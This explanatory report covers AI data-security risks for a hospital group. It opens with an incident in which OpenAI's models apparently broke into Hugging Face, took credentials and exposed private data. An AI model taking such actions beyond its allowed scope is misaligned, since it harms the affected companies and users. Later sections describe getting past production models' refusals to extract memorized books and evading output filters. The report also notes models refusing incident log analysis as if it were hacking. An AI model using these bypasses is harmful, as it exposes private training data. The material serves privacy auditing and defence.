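The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. A fuller timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), identified the customer content as five datasets, apparently of benchmark problems and solutions. OpenAI's models also read records of users' searches. The stolen credentials included some for databases, cloud services, source code and internal messaging, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models also copied some private evaluation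 data into a public dataset. SANS, a security training organisation, was therefore too reassuring when it said in an early summary that no user data was taken.

The credentials could have given access to far more than the five datasets. Hugging Face could rule out bulk copying from one internal database because it had kept logs of network traffic, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze. Without such logs, a company may have to assume that intruders copied everything they could access.

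Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, with a language model helping to sort real alarms from false ones. Several tools had raised alerts earlier, but noze reports that nobody connected them during the attack. SANS recommends planting decoy credentials that no legitimate program uses, so that any attempt to use one is a clear sign of an intruder. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

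The investigation risked exposing data to another supplier. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it looked like hacking, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). It then ran an open-weight model on its own servers, so the credentials in those logs never left the company. The hospital group could choose and test a model for this purpose before an emergency.

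Hugging Face fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and advised users to change their access tokens. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS, and now pages a responder within minutes of a serious alert, any day of the week. OpenAI separated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

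Conventional controls would probably have kept the intrusion much smaller, though they might not have kept the models out, because the models used flaws that nobody had patched yet. A configuration mistake had given one shared account administrator rights over several groups of servers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends established remedies: give each account only the access it needs, make credentials expire quickly, and monitor the accounts that programs use.

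A customer can't apply those remedies on a dataset host's behalf, but the hospital group could encrypt the notes before uploading them and keep the key to itself. Anyone who broke into the host would then be unable to read the notes, though the host would also be unable to preview or search them.

### Forgotten data and open storage

Suppliers that run models can accumulate data too. Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies, and in 2026 attackers used stolen internal credentials to reach some of its customers' data. Da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor* reports that Uber had stored drivers' licence details with Fireworks, and that state filings list at least 7,870 affected people. Fireworks told Uber about the breach on 9 October.

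On 2 November, Fireworks AI told Notion, which makes note-taking software, about a breach that at first seemed to involve only synthetic test data, according to UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Notion deleted its files at Fireworks the next morning, but data had already been copied. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer records, including users' conversations with Notion's AI, might have leaked.

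Better protection of Fireworks' credentials might have stopped the attackers, and its customers could have reduced the amount of data available to steal by sending less and deleting it sooner. A provenance record that distinguished real records from synthetic ones could also have prevented several days of uncertainty. The two customers' own security tools were unlikely to detect someone reading files on Fireworks' servers.

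302.ai, a service that gives users access to many AI models, left 17.6 million files in cloud storage that anyone on the internet could open without a password, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. The 22.7 terabytes were mostly images, video and audio, with some chat logs. Researchers from the news site Cybernews found the files in early August 2026, and the company closed access about a month later.

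A basic setting that blocks public access would have prevented this. The files were also unencrypted, but the cloud provider's standard encryption might not have stopped anyone the storage settings let in. The company could have found the mistake by trying to open its own storage from an outside computer without a password. The hospital group could run this test automatically every day. Access logs, if 302.ai kept them, would show whether anyone else had copied the files during that month.

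### What to agree with a supplier

The hospital group's contract with its labelling company should name the files the company will receive, the subcontractors who may see them and the date for deleting them. It should also require the company to report a suspected breach within a set number of hours, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what leaked, so that the group can change its keys and warn patients sooner. A certificate of deletion doesn't prove that the files are gone, because the group can't search the company's laptops.

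The group can get some independent warning of a leak by adding a few invented patients to each supplier's copy, with different names for each supplier. If one of those names turns up for sale, the group will know which copy leaked. The engineers must remove the invented patients before training, and the method only works if somebody finds the stolen notes.

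## Measuring how much training data a model can reproduce

The hospital group's model may have memorized parts of the notes, even if every copy of them is secure. The group can't find out which parts by searching the weights, so it has to test what the model will write.

A model that has memorized a passage assigns it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that passage. Membership inference means determining only whether a record was in the training data, and it can succeed without recovering any text. For example, an attacker who already has a copy of a clinical note might find that the model predicts it much better than similar notes, which suggests that the note was in the training data. If the model was trained only on notes from an addiction clinic, the presence of a man's note in that data would show that he had been a patient there.

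In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated a lot of text with a model, then used membership inference to pick out passages that probably came from its training data. They also faced a problem of definition, which *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes. A model told to repeat a passage will often do so whether or not it was trained on it, so Carlini's team excluded such prompts. Later researchers mostly settled on a simpler test, in which they give the model the first 50 tokens of a known training passage and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

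### Why a model memorizes some passages

Repetition is one of the strongest influences on how much training data a model can reproduce. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set, some once and others up to 50 times. They gave each fine-tuned model the text that preceded an address or number and checked whether its output contained that item. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the items that occurred ten times. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only with items that occurred 50 times, and VaultGemma 1B, whose developers pre-trained it with differential privacy, never reached it.

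Each model went through the data three times, so ten copies meant thirty exposures. The fine-tuning also taught the models to pick personal details out of text, which may have made leaks more likely. Ten copies is still not many for a hospital, because doctors copy text from one note into the next, and the name, phone number and history of a patient with a long illness can appear in dozens of notes.

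Models also memorize some passages that are rare in the training data. A model can often predict a common phrase from its general knowledge of the language, but it can predict an odd remark about one patient only by memorizing it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines why some of these passages survive further training on other text. In the Pythia models, training on other data kept weakening the memory of heavily repeated passages, so the models needed the repeats to relearn them. Memorized passages that occurred five times or fewer were mostly unaffected, because the other updates changed the weights in directions that hardly affected them. The study covered only 32 passages of each kind, so this explanation is preliminary.

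Larger models generally memorize more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested two sizes of Meditron, a medical model, on clinical guidelines from its training data. The 7-billion-parameter version reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens in about 10% of its outputs, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in about 22%. The hospital group's model also has 70 billion parameters, while most fine-tuning experiments use models a tenth of that size or smaller.

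Fine-tuning sets are usually small, and developers train on them in several passes. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested LLaDA-8B, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, before and after five training passes over emails from the energy company Enron. Extraction almost never worked before this training. Afterwards, between 18% and 35% of what the attacks recovered was correct, depending on the method. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz et al., 2026) also examines the language of the text and the task as influences on memorization, so results for English emails may not carry over to, say, German discharge letters.

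### From token probabilities to the chance of a leak

A language model writes one token at a time. The probability that it writes a particular continuation is therefore the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the prompt and all the tokens before it:

P(continuation | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₗ

where l is the number of tokens. Even confident predictions soon multiply down to a small number. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, it will produce a particular 50-token passage with a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use this example to show how unusual some of their results were. Llama 1 30B completed a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of about 35%, which takes an average of nearly 98% per token.

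Someone who has the weights can calculate this without generating any text, because one run of the model over a known passage gives the probability of every token in it. This makes it practical for the hospital group to test thousands of notes.

An attacker can also ask more than once. If a continuation has probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

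1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a probability p = 0.01 of reproducing a training passage, 100 independent tries give about a 63% chance of reproducing it at least once. For a 95% chance, the probability that all n tries fail, 0.99^n, must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1. The attacker therefore needs 299 tries, which a customer's software could make in a few minutes. When p is small, the number of tries needed for a 95% chance is about 3/p.

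The simpler test misses many passages that a model can reproduce. It uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives only one answer to each prompt. If a passage has a 1% chance of appearing in each sampled answer, the test will miss it whenever the greedy answer differs from it by even one token, but a customer who samples 299 answers will probably see it.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

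A high probability isn't proof of memorization either. Most people who have worked in a hospital could finish the sentence "The patient denies chest pain and shortness of" without having read the note. The repeated-passage problem from 2021 is an extreme case. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. It copied 70.1% of the first group and 70.6% of the second, so its success didn't depend on having seen the passages in training.

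They turn this comparison into a test with a known error rate:

1. Choose the candidates, which are the training passages to test.
2. Choose the controls, which are passages the model never saw. They should match the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable they are.
3. Decide on an acceptable false-positive rate, α, before looking at any scores.
4. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way, for example by the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50.
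5. Sort the scores of the N controls from highest to lowest. The threshold is the K-th score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.
6. Count a candidate as memorized only if it scores above the threshold, and report the false-positive rate and the choice of controls along with the result.

With 9,999 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, K is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. If a tester adds a passage that the model never saw and that is just like the controls, it is equally likely to land in any of the 10,000 places in the combined ranking. It beats the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The lowest false-positive rate that N controls can support is 1/(N + 1). The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so a tester who tries 10,000 unmemorized passages should expect about ten false alarms.

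OLMo 2 32B suits this test because its developers published the training data. The test used 5,000 training passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023 and, as controls, 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next ten exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls. The second figure is the false-positive rate, about 24% as high as the first. Without the controls, researchers would have attributed all of the 7.54% to memorization.

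Short matches are more common than long ones but much weaker evidence of memorization. With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. That rate came from a single match, which turned out to be in the training data after all. Cooper and colleagues also scored the passages by probability. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting that rate, they found memorization in 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the ten-token ones.

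### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A single document, such as a book, offers no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author, published after the training data ended. They removed the newer book's quotations from older works and used the highest remaining score as the threshold. The newest *Hunger Games* novel, for example, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which would have been in the training data from other sources.

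The probability thresholds ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*. A probability of 10^-21 can count as evidence of memorization because no 50-token passage of the author's unseen prose had a higher probability.

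Someone who can only sample answers could not realistically extract such a passage. They would need about 3 × 10^21 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it passes the matched test and someone could extract it in a realistic number of tries. If 100,000 tries per passage is realistic, exact extraction can recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

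The hospital group needs both figures. The smaller one is closer to what a customer could get through the API. A thief with the weights can go beyond sampling and use software to search systematically for the most probable continuations. Cooper and colleagues used such a search in a 2025 study to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the book's first line.

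That study also shows why an average is a poor safety measure. Passages with at least a 1% chance of extraction covered about 91% of the Harry Potter book but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. A low average for the hospital's notes could mean that every patient has a small risk or that a few have a very large one.

### Books from commercial products

Those experiments used models that anyone can download. Commercial products add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse some requests and filtering its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether products with these safeguards still reproduce training text. They gave each product a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request.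 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, but the team got past their safeguards after 258 automated attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

The results for the first Harry Potter book count only close matches at least 100 words long:

| Product | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
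| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the products by risk, because the team chose different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which kept its share to 4.0%, or about 3,200 words. The team recovered other memorized text from it by starting from later chapters, so a refusal can stop one line of questioning while the text remains in the weights.

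Most of the team's attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and the attempt failed at the first step on every product. The team ran the experiments in August and September 2025, told the companies, and waited 90 days before publishing. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages are an outdated guide to current products.

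Famous novels are also close to a worst case, since copies and quotations of them are all over the internet. No clinical note has that kind of exposure before fine-tuning. The experiment's main lesson for the hospital group is that it shouldn't rely on refusals to stop the model from revealing memorized notes.

### Leaks that an exact match misses

Tests that count only exact matches miss near-copies that still leak information, such as "58 year old" where a patient's note has "58-year-old". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how much exact matching misses. They tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data, using 50-token continuations. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the passages exactly. Counting every passage with at least a 0.1% chance of exact extraction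 raised this to 1.42%, and allowing up to five token changes raised it to 2.57%. The last figure is a minimum, because the method follows only the most promising continuations. Rates for text outside the training data stayed near zero.

Exact matching missed more extractable passages in larger models. For *The Great Gatsby*, allowing small differences from the original text added 76 passages in Llama 2 7B and 1,606 in Llama 2 70B. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space next to a dash.

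A model may also reproduce nearly all of a passage but get one or two tokens wrong. Chen and Shokri's *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* classifies about 90% of training passages as partly memorized in this way. That figure is hard to interpret without matched controls, since a good model also predicts many tokens correctly in text it has never seen. The paper's attack is more informative than the figure. It compares the token probabilities that an API returns with those from a second model, and uses the difference to correct the errors. In some cases it recovered ten-token continuations in which greedy decoding got one or two tokens wrong. An audit that checks only the model's text will miss this risk if customers can also see the probabilities.

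Models sometimes reproduce the content of their training data in different wording. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) measured this in software, where it's possible to check whether two differently written programs do the same thing. The researchers gave each model the first line of a function from its training data, along with the code before it, and had the model write the rest. An AI coding agent then ran the original and new versions on the same inputs. To rule out good guesses, the researchers also tested a version of each model from before it was trained on that data. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions, only the version trained on them wrote different code that behaved the same way. The researchers had chosen functions with distinctive logic, so the rate for ordinary code may well differ.

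Clinical notes can't be tested by running them, as a program can. The closest test would be to ask the model questions about a patient and compare its answers with those of the original model, which wasn't trained on the notes.

Whether a model can reproduce a passage also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured how probable the continuations of 50,000 web passages were with and without another document in front of the prompt. Adding a document lowered the number of extractable passages overall. But many stayed extractable whatever came first, especially when the prompt included a longer opening from the passage, and some became extractable only with the extra document. Nearly all the changes were in borderline cases. For the hospital group, which offers retrieval, this means testing the model both on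 its own and with retrieved documents in the prompt.

### Models fine-tuned on patient records

In the published experiment closest to the hospital's situation, Li and colleagues at Yale fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to diagnose diseases from 10,000 inpatient records, deliberately leaving in names and other identifying details. They then gave each model the beginning of a training record and checked whether its output matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of that record. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

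| Length of the opening | Outputs with a match before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The column for the original model is a baseline. Given a 500-token opening, that model matched a quarter as often as the fine-tuned one, presumably because records are full of standard phrases. The baseline is imperfect because fine-tuning also teaches a model the hospital's templates, which would help it predict records it had never seen. Records from the same hospital that were left out of fine-tuning would make a stricter control.

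Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The team checked each one against the patient's record. The model may still have guessed some by chance or copied them from the opening, which is more plausible for an age than for a surname.

The team also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records. They found 30 identifying details that the automatic detection tool had missed and 98 other sensitive items, such as family relationships and unusual treatments. Nineteen were about abuse or the use of alcohol and other substances, like the doctor's remark about the drinking of the woman with chest pain. A tool that removes names from notes would miss most of these.

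Stopping training early would have reduced memorization only a little. In the second model, Med-Llama-3, memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Three more passes made the diagnoses less accurate and raised the share of outputs with a match from 7.5% to 11.6%.

Memorized text can also survive later training. After Meditron 7B was fine-tuned on medical exam questions, 7.9% of its outputs still contained 50-token runs from the clinical guidelines it had trained on earlier, down from 8.9% before. So the hospital group can't assume that fine-tuning the model again next year will erase the notes it learned this year.

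### Planted test strings

The group can also measure memorization by planting invented secrets, which researchers call canaries, in the training data. The engineers removed the invented patients that marked each supplier's copy, but for this test they would leave a different set in. Because the group invents the canaries, it knows exactly how often each one occurs and can be sure that it appears nowhere else.

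Carlini and colleagues introduced a score for this in 2019, called exposure, which *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) sets out as

exposure(s) = log₂|R| − log₂ rank(s)

Here s is the planted string, |R| is the number of strings it could have been, and rank(s) is its place when the tester sorts all of those strings from most to least probable under the model. Suppose the group plants an invented patient with a random six-digit record number, which has a million possible values. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 10. A number that the model hadn't memorized would have a random rank, so it would score 10 or more only about once in a thousand times.

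Exposure works for secrets that are too short for the 50-token test, such as record numbers. It can show that the model has learned a record number long before that number appears in an answer.

Noor and colleagues planted email addresses and phone numbers in much the same way and kept 1,000 similar ones out of the training data for comparison. They found that scores that separate training items from unseen ones don't reliably identify which individual items will leak. A group measuring leakage should therefore run an extraction test as well.

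The choice of planted strings affects the result. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compares several kinds, including random tokens, real emails kept out of the training data, and synthetic text. Random tokens look nothing like a clinical note, so a contractor cleaning the data might delete them. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) checked whether planted DNA sequences stood out in a similar way and found that, apart from their length, they were hard to tell from real ones. An ordinary-looking note about an invented patient should also blend in, but the group must keep these notes out of anything doctors use for treatment.

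*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) recommends varying the context around the string in training and what the attacker knows during extraction. It also warns against treating low exposure as a general guarantee of privacy.

### Testing the hospital group's model

The notes that the group's engineers held back as test data are good controls if the engineers divided the notes by patient. Otherwise, one note about the woman with chest pain could be in the training set and another among the controls, and the two may share whole paragraphs. The control then gets a high score, which raises the threshold and hides real memorization.

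Cooper and colleagues consider that error safe because it makes claims of memorization more cautious. This suits a researcher whose work may be used in a copyright trial. Missing a leak is the worse mistake for a hospital checking its own model, so the hospital should search the controls for text copied from training notes and also report results at a looser threshold.

Suppose the engineers pick 10,000 training notes at random, take one 100-token passage from each, and score the second half given the first. They do the same with 9,999 held-back notes and use those scores to set a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 310 training passages beat the threshold, about ten of them could be false alarms, so the estimated rate of memorization is 3%.

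Next, the group estimates how many of the 310 passages a customer could extract. If it would notice an account that sent more than 100,000 similar requests, the threshold is a probability of about 3/100,000, or 0.003%. Suppose 120 of the passages reach that threshold. In a million notes, about 12,000 would then have an extractable passage, or perhaps 11,000 after allowing for false alarms. The true number could be much higher, because the group tested only one passage per note.

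An attacker still needs opening text that gets the model to reproduce a patient's record. A former colleague of the patient or someone with half a leaked record might have it. Many notes also begin with a standard line giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, which isn't hard to guess.

The engineers should then read the 310 passages. When Li and colleagues looked at 400 memorized passages from clinical guidelines, 192 were the same website disclaimer, which harms nobody. But a single passage about a patient's drinking may be reason enough to delay the launch. Testing the model separately on records of patients with many notes or rare diseases also makes sense, since a random sample will contain few of them.

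Suppose that none of the 10,000 passages beats the threshold. By the formula for repeated tries, if 0.03% of such passages were detectably memorized, the engineers would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one, so they can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But even a rate of 0.03% would mean that 300 out of a million patients' notes were detectably memorized.

A negative result also doesn't cover leaks that the test can't detect. A different opening might work, or the model might reveal a diagnosis in new words. Membership inference might succeed even if extraction doesn't. Borderline results can also vary with the hardware. When Eichin and colleagues rechecked passages that other researchers had listed as extractable, 10% to 20% failed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. The result applies only to the weights tested, so the engineers will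 need to repeat the test whenever the group fine-tunes the model again.

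## Limiting and removing training data in a trained model

Suppose the tests show that the hospital group's model has memorized passages from patients' notes. The engineers could have cleaned the notes before training or trained the model differently. Now that the model has learned the passages, they can still filter its answers or try to remove the passages from its weights.

### Cleaning the notes before training

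Masking protects patients if somebody steals the training files, and it also limits what the weights can hold. A model trained on a note with a false name can't reveal the real one. The software should use one false name per patient across all of that patient's notes and shift all of the patient's dates by the same number of days, so that the model can still learn that a rash appeared three days after a new drug.

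Software never finds every identifying detail. If a million notes contain five each and the software catches 99% of them, 50,000 remain. The missed details are often unusual, such as a nickname or a misspelt surname, which models also tend to memorize.

Deduplication means removing repeated text. To remove exact copies, a program computes a hash of each paragraph and keeps only the first paragraph with each hash. Changing a single date produces a different hash, so to find near-copies, the program can instead break each paragraph into overlapping runs of five words and measure how many runs two paragraphs share. Comparing every pair among a million notes would take about 500 billion comparisons. But doctors mostly copy from earlier notes on the same patient, so the group could start by comparing only notes on the same patient. With ten notes per patient, that takes 4.5 million comparisons.

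*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on deduplicated web text produced memorized text about a tenth as often. Deduplication requires few resources and has few drawbacks, but it doesn't help with an unusual passage that occurs only once. It also doesn't catch a fact repeated in different wording, such as one that ten doctors have each put in their own words.

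### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation releases. Here the computation is training, and it releases the weights. Imagine training the model twice, once on all the notes and once on all of them except the note about the woman with chest pain. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different sets of weights. Pure differential privacy requires that

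P(weights fall in S, with the note) ≤ e^ε × P(weights fall in S, without the note)

for every note and every possible group of outcomes S, and also with the two runs swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller one gives stronger protection. At ε = 0 the note would make no difference at all, but neither would any other note, so the model would learn nothing from them. At ε = 2, no outcome can be more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely with the note as without it.

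This limits what an attacker can conclude. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a belief by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the attacker starts with a 1% belief that the note was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99, seeing the weights can raise the odds to at most 7.4 to 99, or about 7%. The limit holds for any later attack on the same weights, even if the attacker knows every other note and has unlimited computing power.

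The guarantee covers whatever unit the engineers chose to protect. If they protect each note separately and one patient has ten, removing the patient means removing ten notes. Each note can multiply the odds by e², so all ten can multiply the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

| Notes about one patient | ε for the patient | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9% |
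| 2 | 4 | 35.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 80.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.99998% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may fall far short of them. But with ten notes, the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker being nearly certain, so it gives almost no protection. The group should treat all of a patient's notes as one unit, and perhaps cap the number it uses from each patient. Deduplication doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't remove different notes about the same patient.

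### How clipping and noise enforce the limit

The usual method changes the training algorithm:

1. Choose a random batch of examples, giving each example the same small chance of being included.
2. For each example separately, compute the gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would make that example more probable.
3. Treat the gradient as an arrow with a length. If it is longer than a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit. This is clipping, and it stops an unusual note from having an unusually large effect.
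4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise to every entry, in proportion to the clipping limit.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
6. Keep a running total of the privacy budget that all the steps have used.

The noise usually follows a bell curve, which doesn't satisfy the pure definition because the ratio of probabilities for some very rare outcomes exceeds any fixed limit. Engineers therefore add a small allowance, δ (delta), to the right-hand side of the formula. The 7% calculation is exact only when δ is zero.

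Google used this method to pre-train VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch.

Those very large batches keep the noise small. The report gives a noise multiplier of 0.614, so the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit. Dividing by the batch size and combining the noise across a billion weights gives a total noise length of about 4% of the limit in one update. With batches of 500, it would be nearly 40 times the limit and would overwhelm anything the model could learn from the examples. In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore advise training a much smaller model, on much larger batches, than one would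 without differential privacy.

The hospital group can't simply copy these settings. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so each had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in a given batch, which reduces the privacy loss from each step. A batch of 518,000 would include more than half of the group's million notes, so the group would need more noise or far fewer steps to stay within the same privacy budget. It can reduce the total noise by training only a small set of added weights.

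### What the guarantee covers in VaultGemma

VaultGemma's unit of protection is a sequence, not a document or a person. The developers sampled most documents fewer than three times but some as many as seven, and each copy counts as a separate unit. Under the formula for pure differential privacy, seven copies would raise ε from 2 to 14. The developers also split long documents into several sequences. Protecting sequences was reasonable for web text with no clear owner, but Sinha and McKenna say that protection per user is better when each piece of data clearly belongs to someone, as a clinical note does.

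They say the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many. That is roughly the right division for the hospital, because a model should learn the usual dose of a common drug from thousands of notes without learning one woman's drinking habits.

VaultGemma's developers also ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages. They detected no memorization, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original text by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison showed some memorization. Repeated sampling might still extract some passages from VaultGemma.

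### The cost in quality

On standard benchmarks, VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The table gives percentage scores for three of the benchmarks in the technical report.

| Model | Easy science questions | Choosing a sensible ending | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
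| GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

In September 2026, researchers still chose VaultGemma as the privately pre-trained model for comparisons. Fine-tuning with differential privacy works with larger models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for this purpose, mentions models with several billion parameters trained on thousands of machines.

Private fine-tuning leaves the pre-training data unprotected, which VaultGemma's developers object to, but this hardly matters for the hospital group because the original model is public and wasn't trained on the notes. The effect on accuracy is a bigger concern. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. They gave it the titles of articles that weren't in its pre-training data,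 had it write the articles, split its text into single claims, and checked each claim against the original article.

| Training | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

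On the AI topics, fine-tuning with ε = 8 brought no measurable benefit. That privacy budget is already loose, because under the pure formula it would let an attacker's belief rise from 1% to about 97%. The group could therefore lose most of the benefit of training the model on its notes and still have a weak formal guarantee.

The privately trained models also filled the gaps with false statements. Noise flattened their predictions, giving wrong tokens a larger share of the probability. Human reviewers saw the same pattern in a small sample of the AI articles. Among the articles that the automatic check had rated more accurate, the source supported 54% of claims without differential privacy and 32% with ε = 16. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, didn't reveal the problem, and the private models often scored better on it. A hospital that relied on perplexity could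 approve a model that writes fluent discharge letters with the wrong medication.

However, private fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage what the model had learned in pre-training. The group might therefore use it to teach a model only the format of a discharge letter, and supply the medical facts by putting the patient's record in the prompt.

### Why near-copies pass an output filter

The group can also check the model's answers before customers see them. To block copied text, a program stores a hash of every 50-token run in the training notes. Each time the model adds a token, the program checks whether the hash of the latest 50 tokens is stored. If it is, the program makes the model choose a different token or stops the answer.

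This filter blocks every exact copy of 50 tokens or more, but changing one token in every 50 is enough to pass it. A 400-word note has roughly 530 tokens, so the model could reproduce it with about ten changes, and a reader would still learn what it says. Blocking shorter runs would help, but a ten-token limit would constantly interrupt standard clinical phrases.

Models often produce near-copies without any prompting trick. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The most probable continuation differed slightly from the original and had a probability of 14.8%, while the exact text had 14.3%. Including a third close version brought the chance of a near-copy to at least 36%. For some other passages, they found no chance of an exact copy but more than an 85% chance of a near-copy, which an exact-match filter would not catch.

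Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked all exact copies of training data in a model's output and found that the model still leaked its training data. Small changes of style in the prompt, such as a request for capital letters, could get around the filter. A filter that looks for names and record numbers will catch some of what exact matching misses, but it won't detect a sensitive remark in ordinary words.

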